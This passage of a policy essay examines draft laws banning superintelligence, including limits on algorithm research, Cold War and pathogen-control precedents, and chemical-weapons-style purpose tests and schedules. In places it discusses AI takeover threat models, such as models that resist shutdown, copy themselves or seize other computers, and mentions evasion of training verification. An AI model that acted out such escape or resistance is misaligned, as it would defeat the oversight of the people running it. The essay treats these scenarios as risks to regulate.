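The list could also help expose secret research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that someone who discovered a better method on a few hidden chips would want to use it on a large cluster, and inspectors monitor the large clusters.

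How well a list of approved techniques works depends on how specific its entries are. If "transformer" is a single entry, developers can change much of the network and still comply, but if every variant needs its own entry, routine changes will have to wait for approval. Approved techniques can also have unexpected effects when combined. Ten approved options for each of six parts of a training recipe would allow a million different recipes, and officials could test only a few of them.

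Improvements in training data are a particular problem because, as Scher says, they are hard to define and detect. Rules could, for example, cap the share of AI-generated text or limit the subjects that the data covers. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that leaving data improvements unrestricted would leave a large gap in a ban, since better data saved more computation than better model design did.

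### Research in the British and American bills

ControlAI's draft for the UK has no general clause on algorithms. It prohibits intentional work on a "technological or scientific objective" that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible, but only if the Home Secretary has specified that objective in regulations. The only objective the Home Secretary must specify is automated AI research. The Home Secretary could later add cheaper training methods, with Parliament's approval, and the maximum sentence for working on them would then be life imprisonment.

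Publishing a paper on algorithms might be illegal even without such a regulation, because the draft also makes it an offence to facilitate the development of superintelligence with reckless disregard for the risk. After a conviction, the court must order relevant algorithms and research records to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed. An unpublished notebook could be destroyed, but a court could hardly have every copy of a paper destroyed after thousands of people had downloaded it.

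In the United States, the summary by Sanders and Casar describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and does not mention research on algorithms separately. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, so researchers would want to know whether "developing" includes publishing a method that somebody else then uses. On an ordinary reading, it does not. The temporary pause on the most advanced AI would affect researchers more directly, because nobody could test a new method in a very large training run until the pause ended.

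### Work near the boundary

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network, and people who fear superintelligence generally want more of it. Suppose a team finds that a third of a model's computation has no effect on its answers, so a developer could leave that part out and train the same model with a third less computation. The MIRI draft has no express exemption for interpretability or alignment research, so the finding is legal only if a one-third saving falls short of a dramatic reduction. It probably does under the article itself, but Scher and colleagues say in their notes that the prohibition needs to cover all research that "might make AIs more efficient to train", which would include the team's work.

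The notes' wording would cover a large part of computer science, but the article's wording would not cover progress made in small steps. Ten improvements of 1.2-fold multiply to about 6.2-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the components they tested improved efficiency by less than twofold. A regulator could combine each laboratory's improvements over a year, but would still miss ten improvements published by ten different universities.

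The article and the notes also differ on methods that make inference more efficient. The first category in Article VIII concerns training methods, and the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. The notes include inference algorithms among the advances to prohibit, with good reason, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. In the earlier example, a company used 3 × 10²³ FLOP on a model's attempts at problems and 6 × 10²² on adjusting its parameters. A method that cut the computation for the attempts tenfold would reduce the total from 3.6 × 10²³ to 9 × 10²², just under the draft's limit for post-training. But the same method would make existing chatbots cheaper to run, and Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

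A mathematical result can affect AI without being about AI. One example would be a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its component frequencies. For n data points, the standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n. A method that took a number proportional to n√(log n) would cut the steps for a million points by a factor of about 4.5, assuming base-2 logarithms and equal constants in the two formulas.

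Most language models make little use of Fourier transforms, although some designs for very long texts do. A faster algorithm for computing them would therefore seem lawful under Article VIII, at least until somebody built a competitive language model around it. A similar discovery about matrix multiplication, which accounts for nearly all the computation in training, would be much more sensitive. If a mathematician with no interest in AI found a practical way to halve the number of operations, every developer could do twice as much training under the compute limit. The article's general test seems to cover such a discovery, but it is less clear that its first category, on methods for training AI, does.

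A textbook on today's methods contains no new research, so the ban on teaching and publishing probably does not apply to it. However, the draft has no clause protecting methods that are already public, and the technical body might class some of them as prohibited. It is harder to say whether the ban covers a book that uses only known techniques but is the first to explain how to combine them. Such a book could help a small group more than most original papers would.

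Research on enforcing the agreement can also show people how to break it. In April the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a post on catching covert distributed training, and anyone who studies that problem has to work out what a competent cheater would do. Scher acknowledges that verification research could guide evaders but thinks the added danger is small. Classifying such work as controlled would let reviewers read it before publication.

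The university group's efficient method is much easier to classify, because a hundredfold saving is dramatic on any reading and the method is for general models. Article VIII forbids the work and its publication, even though the group trains only small, harmless models. A ban based on a capability definition or a compute threshold would not forbid either. The automated laboratory would also be doing restricted research, whether people or AI agents ran the experiments. The small team would probably be safe from Article VIII if it followed a published recipe, but not if it invented a significantly better one.

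### Judging research before the result is known

It is less clear when the university group would break the rule. While the group was testing an idea that might have saved 5%, or nothing, nobody could have said that its research "would materially advance toward ASI". Scher says the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict and does not specify which research a government should ban.

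*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested the design mainly on translation from English into German and French. An official applying Article VIII at the time might reasonably have classed it as research on a specific application. Even the finished results would not have shown whether that classification was right, because the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found years later.

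Biologists have had worse surprises. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus to try to make mice infertile. The altered virus instead killed the mice, including many vaccinated ones. A reviewer who considered only the experiment's purpose, which was pest control, would have missed this danger.

Scher suggests that organisations with relevant expertise register their research plans in advance and submit their results before publication. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 plans, of which 10 would lead to a major advance. If they recognise 80% of those and wrongly stop 10% of the rest, they block 8 dangerous projects and 99 harmless ones, and let 2 dangerous ones through. Someone who expects gradual progress might accept missing two, but someone who thinks one failure could be fatal would want stricter review, even if it stopped many more harmless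 projects. Scher thinks registration would mainly prevent accidental violations and make it harder for deliberate violators to claim ignorance.

The controlled category offers a partial solution, since officials could monitor a project while its importance was uncertain and prohibit it once the result was clear. The university group would then report its method through the secure system and stop work. This depends on people reporting their results, which they may not do if they fear prosecution. ControlAI's draft deals with that fear by requiring a self-reporting scheme for accidental results.

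Officials can often recognise an attempt to improve general training methods, because researchers state that aim in their proposals and compare their results with existing methods. Officials cannot predict how well the attempt will succeed, so a rule based on the aim of research would be easier to apply than one based on its effect. But a rule based on aim would stop many projects that would have failed anyway, and miss discoveries by people who were looking for something else.

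### What earlier controls caught and missed

Scher and colleagues cite several earlier controls on knowledge but note that these precedents show only that governments can adopt such controls, not that the controls will work.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined secrets by subject. Restricted Data meant "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material or using it for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen with no government contract, thought of it, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. Because the subject alone determined secrecy, officials did not have to predict what a discovery would lead to. But the definition also covered civilian power, and Congress had to loosen the law in 1954 so that private companies could build a nuclear industry.

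The law could not stop people from working out the secrets for themselves. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified material and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine then ran the article, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government may treat privately created information as secret from the moment it is created.

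As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a hydrogen bomb from Morland's article, because a builder would also need fissionable material. Someone with an efficient training method would need only computers, which many people already own. A rule covering all data about training general-purpose AI would also restrict a much broader subject than bomb design, which few people need for anything except bombs. It would apply to ordinary university courses.

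The United States controlled exports of cryptography rather than research on it. Until 1996 it classed encryption software as a munition, and companies often sold foreign customers versions with shorter, weaker keys. The controls did not stop programmers abroad from writing their own software. Exporters also needed a licence to send encryption code abroad on a disk, but not to send the same code in a printed book.

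Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel decided in his favour in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to have more judges rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they reached a decision. An AI researcher could use Bernstein's arguments, but the case set no binding precedent.

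The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American officials forbid inventors from disclosing the contents of their patent applications. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography, according to Scher and colleagues. The law would not cover the university group, because it wants to publish its method and does not need a patent.

At Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines for different kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and set precautions for the rest according to the risk. A laboratory could tell from its own plans which rule applied. However, the guidelines were voluntary, and the US government's later version bound only institutions that took its research money. The Soviet Union meanwhile used genetic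 engineering in a secret weapons programme.

American officials relaxed many of the limits as experience showed that the work was safer than scientists had feared. AI regulators could learn in the same way if progress is gradual. But if people might not recover from the first serious failure, regulators could not safely try a restricted method at full scale to find out whether the restriction was necessary.

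US rules on risky pathogen research have switched between listing what they cover and describing it. A 2012 policy covered only projects that used one of 15 listed agents and might produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. The list was easy to check but incomplete. Canadian researchers later built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post. Their work could help somebody recreate smallpox, but the policy would not have covered an American laboratory doing the same, because horsepox was not on the list.

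In 2017 the US health department adopted a framework that instead defined research by its danger, covering work likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The framework could apply to an unlisted virus, but only if someone predicted the result, and the department reviewed only a handful of projects under it. A 2024 policy combined a longer list with descriptions of experiments. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy and to pause federal funding for dangerous research that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes. Because the order includes research that "achieves" such an outcome, it would cover an accident like the mousepox experiment, but only after the virus had been created.

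The MIRI draft also combines a list with a description, but its list names what is allowed. A training technique missing from the list would be illegal in a monitored run, whereas the 2012 policy did not cover viruses missing from its list. Below 10²² FLOP, the draft has the same weakness as the 2012 policy, because nobody checks the list and only the description in Article VIII applies.

### Speech, safety research and secrecy

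Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting publication and funding. In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithms would face a serious constitutional challenge, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop publication in advance. Restricting funding would be much easier legally, since the government can attach conditions to its own grants, as it did for research on recombinant DNA and pathogens. But private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so such conditions would mainly affect universities.

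A government could instead ban experiments but not papers, since running a training method on chips is an activity as well as a form of expression. The university group could then publish a theory but not test it, making the theory less useful to a company. Enforcement would be difficult. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developing about half of them took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

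A research ban might also prolong itself by slowing work on alignment. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could lift the agreement once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, so delaying their work would delay the end of the ban. Supporters of the ban can reply that existing models remain available for study and that the draft's plan directs the world's resources towards alignment. The technical body can also allow exceptions for safety evaluations, although that clause concerns training runs, not research. These replies will not satisfy people who think the most useful experiments need more capable models than today's.

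An explicit exemption for safety research would help, but companies could exploit it without being dishonest. Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, partly to make AI do what people intend. It later became one of the main methods behind ChatGPT. A safety exemption would very likely have covered the original research, which did a great deal to make language models commercially useful.

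Secrecy can also cause problems. If laboratories could not publish restricted work, outside scientists could not check whether officials had classified it sensibly. A halt in publication can also reveal that important work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

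Scher and colleagues warn that bad actors could use the means of enforcement to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research. One proposed safeguard is software that reviews a laboratory's code and reports only violations, so that inspectors don't see the rest. They add that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument assumes somebody could control one, though elsewhere they consider this unlikely.

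### How many researchers the ban would affect

The draft's estimates of the number of people involved vary enormously with how widely officials draw the boundary.

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About a million |
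| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Scher and colleagues got the figure of 5,000 by adding up the contributors six developers named for their models, 2,708 in all, and allowing for companies that publish no such lists. Officials could plausibly keep in touch with 5,000 people. But the chip categories could involve the hardware companies' million employees, although perhaps only a few thousand of them do crucial research. The ban on teaching also applies to universities.

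Monitoring is easier because so few people have the relevant skills, but this also means that a few defectors could matter a great deal. Nobody can confiscate what a researcher remembers, and Scher notes that the secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. But governments can offer researchers other work. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling this on the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful employment.

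Scher guesses that criminalisation would cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level. If methods now improve threefold a year and the rate of progress is proportional to effort, a hundredfold gain would take about 42 years at 10% effort, compared with 4.2 years now. But the last researchers to leave a field may be the most productive, in which case progress would slow by less than effort falls. If progress depends on the square root of effort, for example, the same gain would take about 13 years. Either delay would give governments much more time to adjust a compute threshold. Neither calculation applies to the kind of discovery Byrnes expects, which could be made on ordinary computers by a few determined people, the people least likely to obey the ban.

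## The purpose test and the control lists in chemical and biological weapons treaties

A list of forbidden techniques cannot include one that nobody has invented. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, faced the same problem with poisons. They banned every toxic chemical held for a prohibited purpose, including chemicals still unknown, and used lists mainly to decide what inspectors should check. Scher names this treaty and the older Biological Weapons Convention among the precedents for an agreement on superintelligence. An AI treaty could easily copy their structure, but their definitions would be harder to adapt because they depend on what the owner of a substance intends to do with it.

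### Toxic chemicals and permitted purposes

Article II of the chemical treaty defines toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Diplomats call this the general-purpose criterion. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections, publishes the full text.

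The treaty's definition of a toxic chemical is very broad. It covers anything whose chemical action on living things "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals". The rule also covers precursors, which in this treaty are the ingredients used at any stage of making a toxic chemical. Without an exception, it would outlaw bleach, anaesthetics and much of the chemical industry. The treaty therefore permits four kinds of purpose:

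- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not rely on poisoning anyone, such as toxic rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

The type and quantity held must also fit the claimed purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of the nerve agent sarin, but that work would not justify holding five tonnes. Inspectors can therefore check a claimed purpose against what they find in the storeroom.

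Chlorine is the standard example, because waterworks need it and armies have used it as a weapon. German forces released about 160 tonnes near Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies. Factories now make more than 55 million tonnes a year, according to *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on The Trench, the blog of the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders.

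Suppose a town of 10,000 people uses 200 litres of water per person per day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre. It needs about 1.5 tonnes of chlorine a year, and a tank holding that much is not a weapon. If an official sells one cylinder to a militia that plans to gas a village, that cylinder becomes a chemical weapon, although its contents have not changed. If the town holds 500 tonnes, its officials cannot credibly claim that all of it is for drinking water, because that much would last more than 300 years.

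Such a broad definition can also cover trivial cases. American prosecutors charged a Pennsylvania woman, Carol Anne Bond, under the law that implements the treaty. She had put irritant chemicals on the door and car of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned Bond's conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault.

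### Three lists for inspectors

The treaty's annex sorts certain chemicals into three lists, called schedules, each with its own controls. The criteria below come from the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*.

| Schedule | What puts a chemical on it | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High risk, for example because of past use as a weapon, and little or no permitted use | Sarin, ricin | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection only; production mainly at one small, inspected site |
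| 2 | Significant risk, or importance in making other listed chemicals, and no large commercial production | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Declarations and inspections above set amounts; almost no trade with non-members |
| 3 | Past use as a weapon or a similar risk, but possibly large commercial production | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Declarations above a higher amount; lighter inspections |

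A British site, for example, has to declare its plans for the coming year if they include making more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, according to the UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). Schedule 1 chemicals are the most strictly controlled, but the controls cost industry little because these chemicals have almost no commercial use.

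The ban is not limited to chemicals on the schedules. According to the annex, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is on none of them, according to The Trench, because the negotiators did not expect anyone to choose it as a weapon again and because the world produces far too much for inspectors to track. For unlisted chemicals of this kind, the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* suggests that countries adopt their own measures, such as secure storage and export controls.

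### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet nerve agents. The Trench's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the group may include more than 100 related structures and did not appear in the convention's Annex on Chemicals. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered Novichoks in 2011 but could not verify any of the published claims about them.

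Under the general-purpose criterion, this poison was a chemical weapon without any amendment to the treaty, because it was toxic and murder is not a permitted purpose. If the schedules had defined the ban, a country could have lawfully stockpiled it for two decades.

Members later added Novichoks to Schedule 1 so that countries would have to declare them and inspectors could check. According to the Arms Control Association, this was the first approved change to that list since 1997. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of molecules, defined by a common core with four variable parts. Kelle calculates that the families include about 300 billion possible molecules, even without counting ring-shaped variants. Critics objected that some of these might not be very toxic. Russia's version of the same two families covered only seven molecules, which reduced the risk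 of including too much but made the list easier to evade.

Members adopted both versions, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW (2019). About ten weeks later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a related nerve agent. Its structure combined features of several newly listed agents, but it was still not on any schedule. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

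The purpose test made both poisonings illegal but did not prevent them. The Salisbury poison later killed a woman in nearby Amesbury. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* reports that Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. Russia denied responsibility. In July 2026 Britain imposed further sanctions, on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). The chemical weapons ban can survive such violations, but people who fear a sudden takeover by a superintelligence think a ban on developing one could not survive a single violation.

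### The biological treaty and its missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a purpose test but no schedules. Article I, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to spread them for hostile purposes. The convention has 189 member countries and only 15 articles, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

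Quantity is a weaker guide to purpose for living things than for chemicals. A vaccine maker may need only one vial of a dangerous bacterium, but bacteria that divide every half hour could in principle increase 280 trillion-fold in a day. An inspector who found only the vial could not rule out a weapons programme that planned to grow more.

The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, which *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) calls a fatal gap in enforcement. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly disguised as civilian drug research. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The programme plainly violated Article I, but nobody had the power to inspect it and check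 whether its stated purpose was real.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information in 1986 and set up an expert group on verification in 1991. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it thought inspectors would miss cheats and expose company secrets. Negotiators are still working on verification. In September 2026 they had five days of talks left before they had to report to a review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

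### Policing and defensive research

A government can also exploit a permitted purpose openly. The chemical treaty lets police use tear gas on a crowd and forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare, but it does not define law enforcement. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in a powerful anaesthetic gas, which killed more than 120 hostages. Russia could call this law enforcement. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* notes that the treaty does not name such chemicals, although its general definition includes any chemical that temporarily incapacitates people. Members decided only in 2021, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement.

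Defensive research raises a similar problem, because people who want to protect themselves from a weapon may have to make one. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomb, without live germs, to learn how well it would work. Its lawyers considered this defensive, but other American officials thought the treaty prohibited building a germ bomb, whatever the reason.

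An AI treaty with the same exceptions would probably lead to the same disputes. A police force could justify a model that manipulates people as a tool against organised crime, and a defence ministry could justify a superintelligence as protection against a rival's.

### A purpose test for superintelligence

None of the three AI drafts contains a general-purpose criterion. One modelled on Article II might read:

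> Prohibited AI means any general-purpose AI system, and the parameters, data, software and chips used to make it, except where intended for permitted purposes, provided that the type of system and the amount of computation fit those purposes.

The permitted purposes would presumably include medicine, science, commerce, and research on protecting people from AI. The clause has to cover a broad class of AI systems, because the purpose test then exempts those built for permitted purposes. If the clause covered only systems able to overpower humanity, the exemption would let anyone build one for a peaceful purpose.

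Such a clause could cover methods that no list mentions. Suppose someone discovered the simple learning method that Byrnes expects and used it on a gaming computer to build a system for seizing power. The training run would be below every compute threshold and the method would be on no list, but its purpose would make the project illegal from the start.

The MIRI draft achieves some of this without a purpose test. In the parallel version on the website If Anyone Builds It, countries may not develop superintelligence "by any means", so a superintelligence developed within every other limit would still be illegal. The ban on activities that lead towards superintelligence is narrower, because the later articles limit it. A drafter who wanted to guard against an AI equivalent of Novichok could follow the chemical annex and state that the limits on computation and research do not define what is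 prohibited. Developers would then be less sure what they could lawfully do.

Few authors have worked out the analogy in detail. Mind Matters (2020), a news and analysis site, published a proposal for an international ban on using AI to cause harm intentionally and directly, modelled on the chemical weapons ban. The proposal excludes accidents, which makes the purpose test fit much better. *Optimising society to constrain risk of war* argues more generally that a treaty could partly constrain the danger from superintelligence, as treaties do for other weapons. But the Centre for Future Generations' *Double edged tech* says it is unclear whether rules made for chemical and biological weapons could assess the abilities of a technology as general as advanced AI.

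### Schedules for systems, training runs and techniques

An AI treaty could have schedules even without a purpose test. The table shows one possible version, using the compute limits from the MIRI draft.

| Schedule | Systems | Training runs | Techniques | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models able to automate AI research or resist shutdown | General-purpose, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Letting a system train its own successor | Ban, or use at one international site |
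| 2 | Models able to work unsupervised for days | General-purpose, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | New methods that greatly reduce the computation needed | Approval and inspection; no transfers to non-members |
| 3 | Powerful specialised models | Specialised, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Distillation, large-scale reinforcement learning | Declaration and occasional inspection |

The chemical schedules depend on the worst poisons having little other use, which is not generally true of dangerous AI capabilities. A model that can automate AI research can probably also automate much ordinary software work, so companies would fight hard to keep it off an AI equivalent of Schedule 1. A few AI capabilities are like sarin in having little other use. For example, hardly any customer needs a model that can disable its own off switch, so banning that ability would have little commercial cost if developers could remove it without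 damaging the rest of the model.

Publishing a schedule can also spread the knowledge it is meant to control. Diplomats often raised this worry about the Novichok proposals, Kelle reports. The risk is greater with AI techniques, because someone who reads the formula of a nerve agent still needs ingredients and a laboratory, while someone who reads about a better training method may need only a computer. Officials could instead describe broad families of methods, as the three Western countries did with molecules, but they would then ban some harmless methods too.

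Scholefield and colleagues review several proposals that resemble the single small site for Schedule 1 chemicals. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training runs above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵. In a proposal separate from their own draft treaty, Miotti and Wasil would give an international consortium the sole right to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

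The chemical site is safe partly because it is small. Its country may hold no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, and the site may not supply industry. The AI laboratories would instead build the largest models in the world, although Bilge's upper limit is a little like the one-tonne limit. A shared laboratory would stop countries from racing each other, but it would not help if the model itself were dangerous, whoever owned it.

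### What would count as quantity

For AI, the nearest equivalent to tonnes is the number of chips. A hospital that uses AI to read scans might need a few dozen. It couldn't justify having 10,000, just as the town couldn't justify having 500 tonnes of chlorine. Comparing the number of chips with their purpose is less useful for a company that sells a general assistant to hundreds of millions of people, because almost any number would fit.

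A treaty could also limit the quantity of computation used in training, but that only helps before or during training. A finished model is more like a bacterium than a poison because it is easy to copy. If it has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in under 15 minutes. A limit of one research copy per laboratory would therefore be much harder to enforce than a limit of one gram of sarin. Inspectors could still limit how many copies run at once by counting chips. This would reduce many dangers, but perhaps not the danger of takeover if a single copy could take control of other people's computers.

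### Dangerous systems with peaceful purposes

The company behind the record run, the first test case, wants to sell a better assistant and has no hostile purpose. A large general-purpose model is the usual type for that product, and the company can plausibly say that the best product needs the most computation. The purpose test would therefore allow the run. The company's honest intentions would make no difference if the model then took over, so for someone who accepts the takeover premise, the test would allow the project that a ban most needs to stop.

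A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes a nuclear bomb as "an instrument rather than an agent", whereas a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. Chlorine is also an instrument in this sense, because it has no aims of its own that could differ from its owner's.

Chemicals can kill without anyone intending it. In 1984 toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The gas would not have counted as a chemical weapon under the later treaty, because the plant made pesticide. Governments deal with such disasters through safety laws, which they often improve after an accident, but an accident with a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to improve them.

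Germs are a closer comparison because they can multiply and spread after an accident. A vaccine researcher who accidentally created a deadlier virus would not violate the biological treaty, provided that the work had a genuine peaceful purpose and used types and quantities of germs suited to it. This is one reason the United States needed separate rules on pathogen research. A purpose test for AI would likewise need to be paired with a rule on dangerous development, and that rule would provide most of the protection against takeover.

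The chemical treaty makes one exception for factories that produce a forbidden chemical as an unavoidable by-product. They do not count as weapons plants if the chemical makes up no more than 3% of their output and they accept inspection. Dangerous abilities would also be a by-product of the record run. A chemical engineer can separate and destroy a by-product, but nobody can reliably remove one of a model's abilities and keep the rest, because they share the same parameters.

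The purpose test suits people who do not accept the takeover premise and mainly fear criminals and hostile governments. It would leave honest companies alone and apply to someone who trained even a small model to attack hospitals. But such a law would regulate the misuse of AI and would hardly prohibit superintelligence.

### Judging the type of system instead of the intent

A supporter of the analogy could reply that the criterion need not depend on the developer's intent. The biological treaty already refers to types and quantities that "have no justification", which an outsider can judge. The chemical treaty goes further for chemicals on Schedule 1. Industry is not a permitted purpose for them, so a manufacturer may not use sarin in an industrial process even if the product is peaceful.

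An AI rule could similarly forbid large general-purpose systems unless no narrower system would serve the stated purpose. The protein model, the fourth test case, would pass easily. An inspector can confirm that it trains only on protein data, and the task may need all the computation the model uses. Under a compute threshold alone, its developer would have to wait for an exception, so the type-and-purpose test handles this case better.

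The record run is harder to judge. An inspector might argue that existing models already make good assistants, so the company does not need a record-sized one. The company would answer that its customers want fewer mistakes and that larger models make fewer. Whether that benefit justifies the run is a political judgement, and inspectors in different countries would probably disagree. If the treaty rules out commercial justifications for general-purpose runs above a set size, it becomes a compute threshold with exceptions, which is the form the MIRI draft already has.

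| Test | Record run | Protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful intent alone | Lawful | Lawful |
| Peaceful intent, with fitting type and amount | Probably lawful, since assistants are general and large | Lawful |
| No narrower system would serve | Disputed | Lawful |
| Ban on large general-purpose runs, whatever the purpose | Banned | Lawful |
| Ban on all large runs, whatever the purpose | Banned | Banned |

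A rule based on type works only if people can recognise the type before training. Chemists can define a family of nerve agents by its structure, which is a useful guide to the danger even though the Novichok families may include some weak poisons. The design of a neural network is a much weaker guide to what it will be able to do. Inspectors could instead look at the training data and the amount of computation. This would let them distinguish the record run from the protein model, but not identify the first general model capable of takeover.

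A ban would also have to drop the exception for protective research, at least for the most dangerous type, even if a laboratory sincerely wanted to build a superintelligence to learn how to control one. Chemists can study a gram of sarin behind glass, knowing roughly how many people it could kill if it escaped. Alignment researchers can study weaker models instead, but they do not know whether their findings would apply to a superintelligence.

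## Which acts are forbidden and what must be proved

Under a purpose test, a developer's peaceful intention can make a project lawful. Under most criminal laws, by contrast, prosecutors must prove that the accused did a forbidden act, and usually also what the accused intended or knew at the time. The three drafts differ on which acts they forbid and on what intent or knowledge must be proved.

### When the offence begins

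Suppose the company behind the record run approves the project in January and starts training in June. In September the partly trained model becomes a superintelligence, but no one notices. Training ends in October, staff start using the model in November, and the company releases it to the public in February. The verbs in the drafts apply at very different points in this timeline.

| Verb | Where it appears | When it would apply |
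|---|---|---|
| Materially advance | MIRI draft | Perhaps before January, when researchers worked out the methods |
| Seek to develop | MIRI draft | January, if superintelligence is the aim |
| Attempt | Sanders-Casar summary | About June, if superintelligence is the aim |
| Develop | All three | June if the word means the work, September if it means the result |
| Possess | Sanders-Casar bill, for systems with precursor traits | As soon as the model shows a trait |
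| Operate | UK bill | November, or earlier if staff run tests |
| Deploy | All three | November if internal use counts, otherwise February |

The MIRI draft binds countries, which would then have to pass laws for companies. The American rule on precursors is the widest of the three. According to Reason, it bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a listed trait, and deployment includes internal use. The ban on possession would cover everyone who had downloaded such a model, including the small team, and the ban on funding would cover investors.

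People who fear a sudden takeover need the offence to begin by June at the latest. A court could read "develop" to cover work done by then, since people say a firm is developing a drug long before it has one. But prosecutors would have no superintelligence to show the jury in June, and the earlier the offence begins, the more their case depends on the developer's state of mind.

To convict someone of an attempt, American federal courts require intent and a "substantial step" towards the crime, while English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". Buying chips might not be enough under either test, but starting a training run probably would be. English law also lets a court convict someone of attempting the impossible, so an enthusiast who sincerely tried to build a superintelligence on a laptop could be guilty. A company that nearly built one by accident would not be guilty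 of an attempt, because it had no intent to build one.

Sanders and Casar would also penalise anyone who tries to "circumvent" the pause or the ban. This would cover a company that split a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP into four parts to stay below the pause's line of 10²⁵. The term is harder to apply to a company that uses the university group's efficient method to get the same model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its run would comply with the limit, but the company would still have built the kind of model the pause is meant to stop.

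### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Intent would be easy to prove for some developers. Scher and colleagues point out that many AI companies say openly that they aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. After a ban, though, a company could remove that statement from its website and keep training the same models.

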